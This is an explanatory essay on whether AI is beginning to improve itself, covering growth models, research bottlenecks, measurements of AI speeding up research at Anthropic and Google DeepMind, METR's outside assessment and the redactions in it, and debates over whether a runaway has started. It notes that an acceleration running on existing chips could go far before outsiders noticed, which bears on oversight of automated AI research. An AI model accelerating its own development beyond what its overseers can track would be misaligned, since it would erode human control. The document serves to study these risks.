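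When trips around the loop shrink quickly enough, adding the same small amount each time is enough to produce an asymptote. Ord concludes that this kind of growth depends almost entirely on how short the loop can get.

His result also brings out a class of growth that the standard model leaves out, in which the growth rate keeps rising but the quantity stays finite on every date. For example, a quantity could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in that pattern forever. This class lies between exponential growth, which has a constant rate, such as 10% a month, and singular growth, Ord's term for growth with an asymptote, which reaches infinity by a certain date.

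In the standard model, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(2 − 1/r), and any exponent above 1 produces an asymptote. (Ord calls this exponent r, but here r is the returns parameter.) The middle class, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, appears in continuous models only under special conditions, for instance if the rate is proportional to A times its logarithm. That could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Once Ord includes the time each round of improvement takes, the middle class becomes the normal form of accelerating growth.

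Ord thinks the generation time will probably hit a floor. He describes an explosion that begins with exponential growth at human speed. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. This path has no asymptote, but that is little comfort, because even if automation simply made everything ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, people would face a decade of AI progress every year.

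He also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an asymptote from measurements over a short stretch, because whether growth has one depends on the whole curve. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall next year. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured, even if it still can't do other tasks.

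### More researchers or better researchers?

The standard model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out the odd consequence that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining ones. If it takes on new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company spreads the same computing power over more work and gains no extra researchers. A lasting acceleration needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and extra progress in one can't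 make up for too little in the other.

Self-improvement speeds up only if two returns parameters are both above 1. One is efficiency returns, the r of the standard model, which is measured mainly by what it costs to run AI. Tadepalli's central estimate for it is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. On tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a task's difficulty depends on its length, and that longer tasks become rarer in a regular pattern. Under these assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. Counting only progress that came from software, Tadepalli estimates capability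 returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn from the plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from poor historical data. The finding that efficiency is usually the bottleneck is more reliable. It had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

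That is surprising, since most arguments about AI concern what it can't yet do. I suspect the capability estimate is too high. Choosing a good research question may take an expert ten minutes, and an AI that can work alone for a week might still choose badly. If the last tasks to be automated are hard for reasons other than length, capability could be the bottleneck after all. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments use, and it can't describe research that AI has fully automated.

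### Experiments, training time and weak links

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but other obstacles are not. The most serious is probably a shortage of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Twenty million AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but no more chips than before to test them on.

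In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour can replace compute in the first version, but not in the second, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs and a software explosion is impossible.

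Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, but they also make large training runs cheaper, so companies will train still larger models. If useful experiments have to grow in step with those models, they won't end up any cheaper.

A better reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do to predict how a model's performance will improve with size. Gundlach's results count against relying too much on such extrapolation, because the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels. Someone who tested it only on a small scale might have underrated it. The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted, and the companies have published little that would settle it.

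Retraining time is a different kind of obstacle. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, which allows about four generations a year. Forethought replies that more efficient training could progressively shorten the runs. That would help, but a company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a run and to train a more capable model.

Companies can also improve a model without retraining it, for example with better tools or instructions. Forethought cites an analysis in which single techniques like these often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least in particular areas. Ord doubts that an unchanged model could get very far by rewriting the software around it. Even if he is right, slow retraining mostly limits how quickly each cycle of self-improvement can happen. It would rule out an asymptote, but each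 generation could still be much better than the last.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have developed the "weak links" objection, which is that the slowest task limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a job with two steps that use equal amounts of compute. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for one step to almost nothing, the whole job becomes at most twice as efficient. They expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the next obstacle.

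In Tadepalli's equations, the gain from automating research depends heavily on the last few tasks. If AI can do half of all research tasks and no task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour only doubles research output, because people move to the half that still needs them. At 90% automation, output rises tenfold. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, that tasks can partly substitute for each other, the limits are about 6-fold at 50% automation and 370-fold at 90%. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect modest effects from partial automation, but a much weaker one once people have very little left to do.

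The reply to the objection is that AI will keep automating more tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at just 13% of tasks automated, but only if slow tasks can't hold back the rest. Its authors think such bottlenecks are important in reality, but argue that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. The argument is mathematically correct, but according to Chan and colleagues there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will matter.

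A shortage of data could also confine an acceleration to a few fields. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI can instead learn from whether its own attempts succeed. AI research offers similar feedback, but biology often requires slow experiments on living things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could keep accelerating while the broad ones improved at an ordinary pace. Most people might then hear a lot about an intelligence explosion before it changed their work much.

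### Software, chips and the whole economy

The discussion so far has mostly concerned the software loop, in which AI improves the methods for making and running AI. This is the fastest of three loops because a company can use better software on the chips it already has.

In the chip loop, AI helps to design better processors, as it already does, or the machines that make them. But new factories take years to build, and Ord thinks a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. In the third loop, more capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. AI companies already use their revenue to help pay for computing power. If AI raised output across the economy, countries could invest more in the same way.

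The loops reinforce each other. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself. If extra revenue added 0.2 through larger training runs and better data, and another 0.2 through more compute for research, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. So even if software can't sustain an explosion on fixed hardware, one could still happen, but it would probably be slower because the economic loops take longer to complete.

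The difference also matters to governments because, as Forethought points out, most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or the amount of compute that goes into a model. An acceleration that needs new factories would leave visible signs for years, while one that runs on existing chips could advance a long way before anyone outside the company noticed.

Cunningham and colleagues judge that the present loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. METR, where two of them work, adds in a note on the paper that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible (METR, 2026). According to the note, the most uncertain link is how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

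## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps their own researchers. These range from no significant speed-up to twelve times faster, partly because they measure different things. An engineer may produce eight times as much code as before but do research only two or three times as fast, since research also takes reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Labour uplift is how many times faster AI makes researchers at their own work. Progress on the company's models usually speeds up by less than that, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

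### Eight times as much code

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's Anthropic Institute in 2026, gives the best-known figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the shared codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for code that OpenAI's models had written or helped to write.

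Accounts of the eightfold rise use different baselines. Anthropic's introduction compares 2026 with 2021–2025, its main text uses 2024 as the baseline, and *RSI Is the New AGI* uses the first quarter of 2023. The choice matters little as long as the baseline excludes 2025, when output was already climbing.

Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer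 to do that, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

Faster coding has also made code review a bottleneck. People at Anthropic can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so the company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tested this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

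### From lines of code to labour uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about labour uplift. He concludes that it is probably above 2, though others at METR disagree. He begins with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for output that needs more than one input. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, then

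research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and doesn't help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. With eight times as much code and half of researchers' time spent on coding, this labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

That formula might overstate the uplift if extra code is of little use without extra thinking. Kwa replies that researchers choose how to spend their time, so if thinking were the bottleneck, they would spend the hours that AI saved them on thinking. To produce eight times as much code in the 17% of their time left for coding, they would have to code about 23 times as fast, and the hours they gained for other work would still give an uplift of 2.75. If code could easily replace other work, they would spend 95% of their time coding, about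 four times as fast as before, and the uplift would be 3.07.

| Assumption | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| Simplest formula | 2.83 |
| Code and other work replace each other more or less easily | 2.75–2.91 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 1.84–2.08 |

The allowance for long-winded code comes from a 2025 METR trial, in which developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa gives two more reasons why the true uplift might be below 2. Researchers may be writing a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. They may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it fun. He thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

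His estimate depends more on an assumption that he doesn't vary, which is that coding takes half of researchers' time. He chose half because it is roughly the middle of the answers he gets when he asks people. In the simplest formula, eight times as much code gives an uplift of exactly 2 if coding takes a third of their time, and less than 2 if it takes less. He also assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or writing, which lowers his estimate. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast and coding still took half of their time, the simplest formula would give 3.2.

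Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that this is compatible with his estimate, because progress also depends on compute. He uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if compute stays the same, the research speed-up equals the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of about 3.5.

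### What workers report

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its earlier polls had fewer than 20 people each, and METR judged in May that one of them gave little evidence about the level of risk.

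A broader survey suggests why such answers tend to be high. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to the questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than before, even though the project hardly needs one. Value is the better guide to how much AI speeds up research, though people find it harder to estimate.

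Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

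METR's staff had learned this caution from the 2025 trial. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That result is out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that AI slows programmers down. METR began a new trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR found that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR treats its estimate as a likely lower bound on the speedup. METR has since concluded that newer models speed developers up.

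### Can AI do the research itself?

These figures all describe people working with AI, but Anthropic has also tested how much of the research process its models can do alone. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

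In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 combined working hours, perhaps ten times as many as the two people worked. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

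Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing a research direction. To test this, the company found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

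Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than they do. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is therefore more informative than the 64%.

"Shadow evaluations" are a harder test of the same ability. AI systems attempt research questions from unpublished work, so they can't have learned the answers in training, and the researchers who did that work judge the results. The researchers rejected the AI's attempts. They might have been hard to please about their own subject, but they were also well placed to notice when an answer that looked good was wrong or missed the point.

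### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It aimed to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and then to judge how much of the change was due to AI. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They examined Anthropic's records on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

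Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

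Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main publishable evidence was a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

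The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The index also has no natural unit such as hours or metres. METR had to assume how much harder the later tasks are, which determines whether a rise from 150 to 160 is a bigger step than one from 140 to 150. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

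When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for one large jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but there may still have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the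 data quite well.

The benchmarks are becoming less useful because Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of them. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Benchmarks also need questions with clear answers, so nobody knows how far a faster rise in scores reflects faster progress on the open-ended parts of research.

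### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the effect of AI alone is to make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

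The interviews don't establish how much of the speed-up is due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share. They described "signs of life" in AI's ability to work alone on the most important parts of training, but it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions there without people.

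A rival explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may simply have made the same change in training as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

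METR could accept part of this, since it also thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new rate after 2024, which suggests a new training method can produce lasting gains without much help from AI. METR has reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause, but Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't check the 80% guess.

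### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say where it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making its models more capable.

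Anthropic's private evidence doesn't always match what it tells the public. Its public risk report for August said AI had made research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. In the private version, the central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company had passed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

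A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. The company counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was much help, and AI is a plausible cause. When it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, where Cotra works but did not take part in the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

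### Are researchers ten times faster?

In October, Anthropic's staff voted in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, using emoji reactions. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the number may be about right, by working backwards from a doubling in the pace of progress:

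1. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on compute multipliers, which are better methods that give the same result as having several times more compute.
2. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast.
3. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour uplift has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9.
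4. Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. That brings the uplift to about 10.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used, an uplift of only about 3.5 doubles research speed. The estimates differ partly because Cotra counts training compute separately and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Her figure agrees with the Slack polls, but this isn't strong support for either, since people in METR's earlier trial misjudged even whether AI was making them faster.

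### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organization.

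About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of code written by Claude, because an engineer who spends five minutes directing an AI that then writes a thousand lines has contributed to the change. The 88% figure measures how often people are involved, not how much of their time AI saves. The steady index is better evidence that research hasn't sped up much, and it suggests that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster.

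The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be real, because one relies more on AI or has changed its training methods more recently. It may also arise because they use different indexes; METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the index was built. No outside group has published a study of Google DeepMind like METR's of Anthropic. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the situation changed quickly or he used "major" to describe an effect too small to show in the index.

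| Source | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times as much | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Kwa | Labour uplift implied by that code | Probably above 2, central estimate about 2.5 | Assumes coding took half of researchers' time |
| Anthropic | Poll of 130 research staff on their own output | Median of 4 times | People overestimate their own gains |
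| METR | Survey of 349 technical workers | Value 1.4 to 2 times, speed 3 times | Same problem, and few people replied |
| Anthropic | Whether Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | 64% of the time | Cases where the researcher had gone wrong; about 20% in the others |
| Shadow evaluations | AI attempts at unpublished research questions | The authors rejected them | Authors judged answers to their own questions |
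| METR | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8); 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices; 1.4 with all developers | Depends on how the index scales difficulty |
| METR | Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A guess, with the reasons redacted |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of its own capability index | No significant speed-up | The company's own account, with no outside check |

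## Do those measurements show that a runaway has begun?

The evidence from Anthropic points to a doubling in the pace of progress, but it doesn't yet show a runaway. A company might double its pace by buying more chips or finding a better way to train its models, and then continue at the new speed. In a runaway, each improvement brings the next one sooner, so the pace keeps rising even if the company adds no people or chips.

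*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the difference as a ratio between how strongly better AI feeds back into AI research and how quickly further progress gets harder. As with the returns parameter, the dividing line is 1. The ratio can pass 1 before anybody notices progress speeding up, and progress can be very fast while the ratio is below 1. Making researchers more productive in some other way speeds everything up but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change the ratio.

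### Cotra's case

The strongest argument that something like a runaway may be starting rests on Cotra's inference that the doubling that METR estimated implies a labour uplift of about 10.

Progress in methods has to speed up by more than overall progress does, because growth in training compute isn't speeding up too. Suppose training compute and methods each contribute a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the overall pace means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. Training compute still contributes only threefold, so methods have to contribute 27-fold, which would take three years at the original pace.

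If training compute normally contributes less than methods do, the answer falls between 2 and 3. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens her range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The answer could also be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency triples, which would put it at about 3.3 to 3.5.

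To get from methods to labour, she uses a formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of new methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its usual path, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which is why her range is 4 to 9.

Her last step, from there to 10, allows for the easy ideas running out sooner. Anthropic used to offset rising difficulty by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. Its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so the labour uplift from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace.

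A tenfold uplift is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Cotra asks readers to imagine that every researcher lives through ten working days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The chain of reasoning is sound, but it magnifies errors, so the tenfold uplift is much less certain than the doubling it is based on. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. If training compute and methods normally contribute equally, and AI caused all of the speed-up, a figure of 1.3 implies a labour uplift of about 2.6 and a figure of 3 implies 25, even before Cotra's last step.

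### Would the acceleration compound?

If Cotra is right about the uplift, Anthropic's researchers should produce the next model sooner, and that model should speed them up again. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

Some of the evidence looks like the early part of a runaway. In spring 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that AI was making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in late September. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's findings. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

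The rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in about half a year comes from three estimates by three groups with different methods, and part of it may only mean that the spring estimate was too low. It would be a strong sign of compounding if one group had measured it with a single method.

Cotra's last step also counts against compounding. If the uplift has to grow just to hold the new pace, the pace would fall back if the uplift stopped growing. The acceleration compounds only if each new model adds more to the uplift than the rising difficulty takes away. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which favours Cotra, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

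### What else could have doubled the pace?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but then began to doubt them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but not in compute for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend. It probably didn't, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive.

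In Ryan Greenblatt's model, the source of the rule of thumb in the last section, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to have mattered about as much as AI did.

The numbers support this objection less well than they seem to if the true speed-up was 2. If experiment compute supplied a factor of 1.24, a factor of about 1.6 remains. In the same model, explaining that remainder takes a labour uplift of about 7, which Tadepalli considers implausibly high. The objection is much stronger if the speed-up was smaller. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and dividing 1.4 by 1.24 leaves a factor of only 1.13, which a modest labour uplift could explain.

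Extra chips may not have gone to experiments, either. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the extra experiments were partly an effect of AI. They would be part of a feedback loop, though a slower one that depends on money and chip factories.

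### Would Anthropic rather lose 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli argues that a sevenfold uplift would have absurd consequences. If it were real, Anthropic should be more willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than to give up its best AI models.

Both figures follow from ordinary assumptions. Suppose that quadrupling the staff only doubles what they achieve, because people duplicate each other's work. Matching a sevenfold uplift would then take 7 × 7 = 49 times as many people, so a team with AI could lose 48 of every 49 researchers and still keep up with the full team without AI. For compute, Greenblatt's rule gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiments the remaining 0.45. A sevenfold uplift is then worth about eleven times as much compute, so a company could give up ten elevenths of its compute and be no worse off than it would be without AI.

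OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

This question is better than "how many times faster are you?" because people have to name a price to answer it. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers. People who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive. Tadepalli's own review of METR's report took eight hours instead of perhaps a week, a fivefold gain, but that was one short stretch of work that was well suited to AI.

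Still, 1.3 and 7 measure different things. The OpenAI question compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, so the 1.3 leaves out everything researchers had gained from AI up to that point. If GPT-5.2 had made them 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, the total would be about 2, which is close to the lower estimates in the last section but far from 7. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do, and nobody has published Anthropic's answers to the same question.

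Tadepalli also takes Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence that AI's help with research doesn't yet decide which lab leads. In the spring, its public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that it was no longer a frontier lab. By November its new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks, although the company reported much less acceleration from AI than METR had found at Anthropic.

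That seems right, and it counts against the idea that one company already has a permanent lead. It is weaker evidence on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, because a company with plenty of chips can catch up by spending more, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have better models that they haven't released.

### Naam's missing factor of five to ten

In September, before METR published its assessment, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no runaway was near. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and he allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

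His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which makes it possible to reconstruct roughly how a figure like this arises. The model measures capability in points on Epoch AI's index:

1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.
2. With r at about 1, the next tripling of efficiency takes about three times as much research effort.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, the 7 points must therefore supply that threefold increase in effort without extra people or chips. This works out at about 15% more research effort for each point.

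Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

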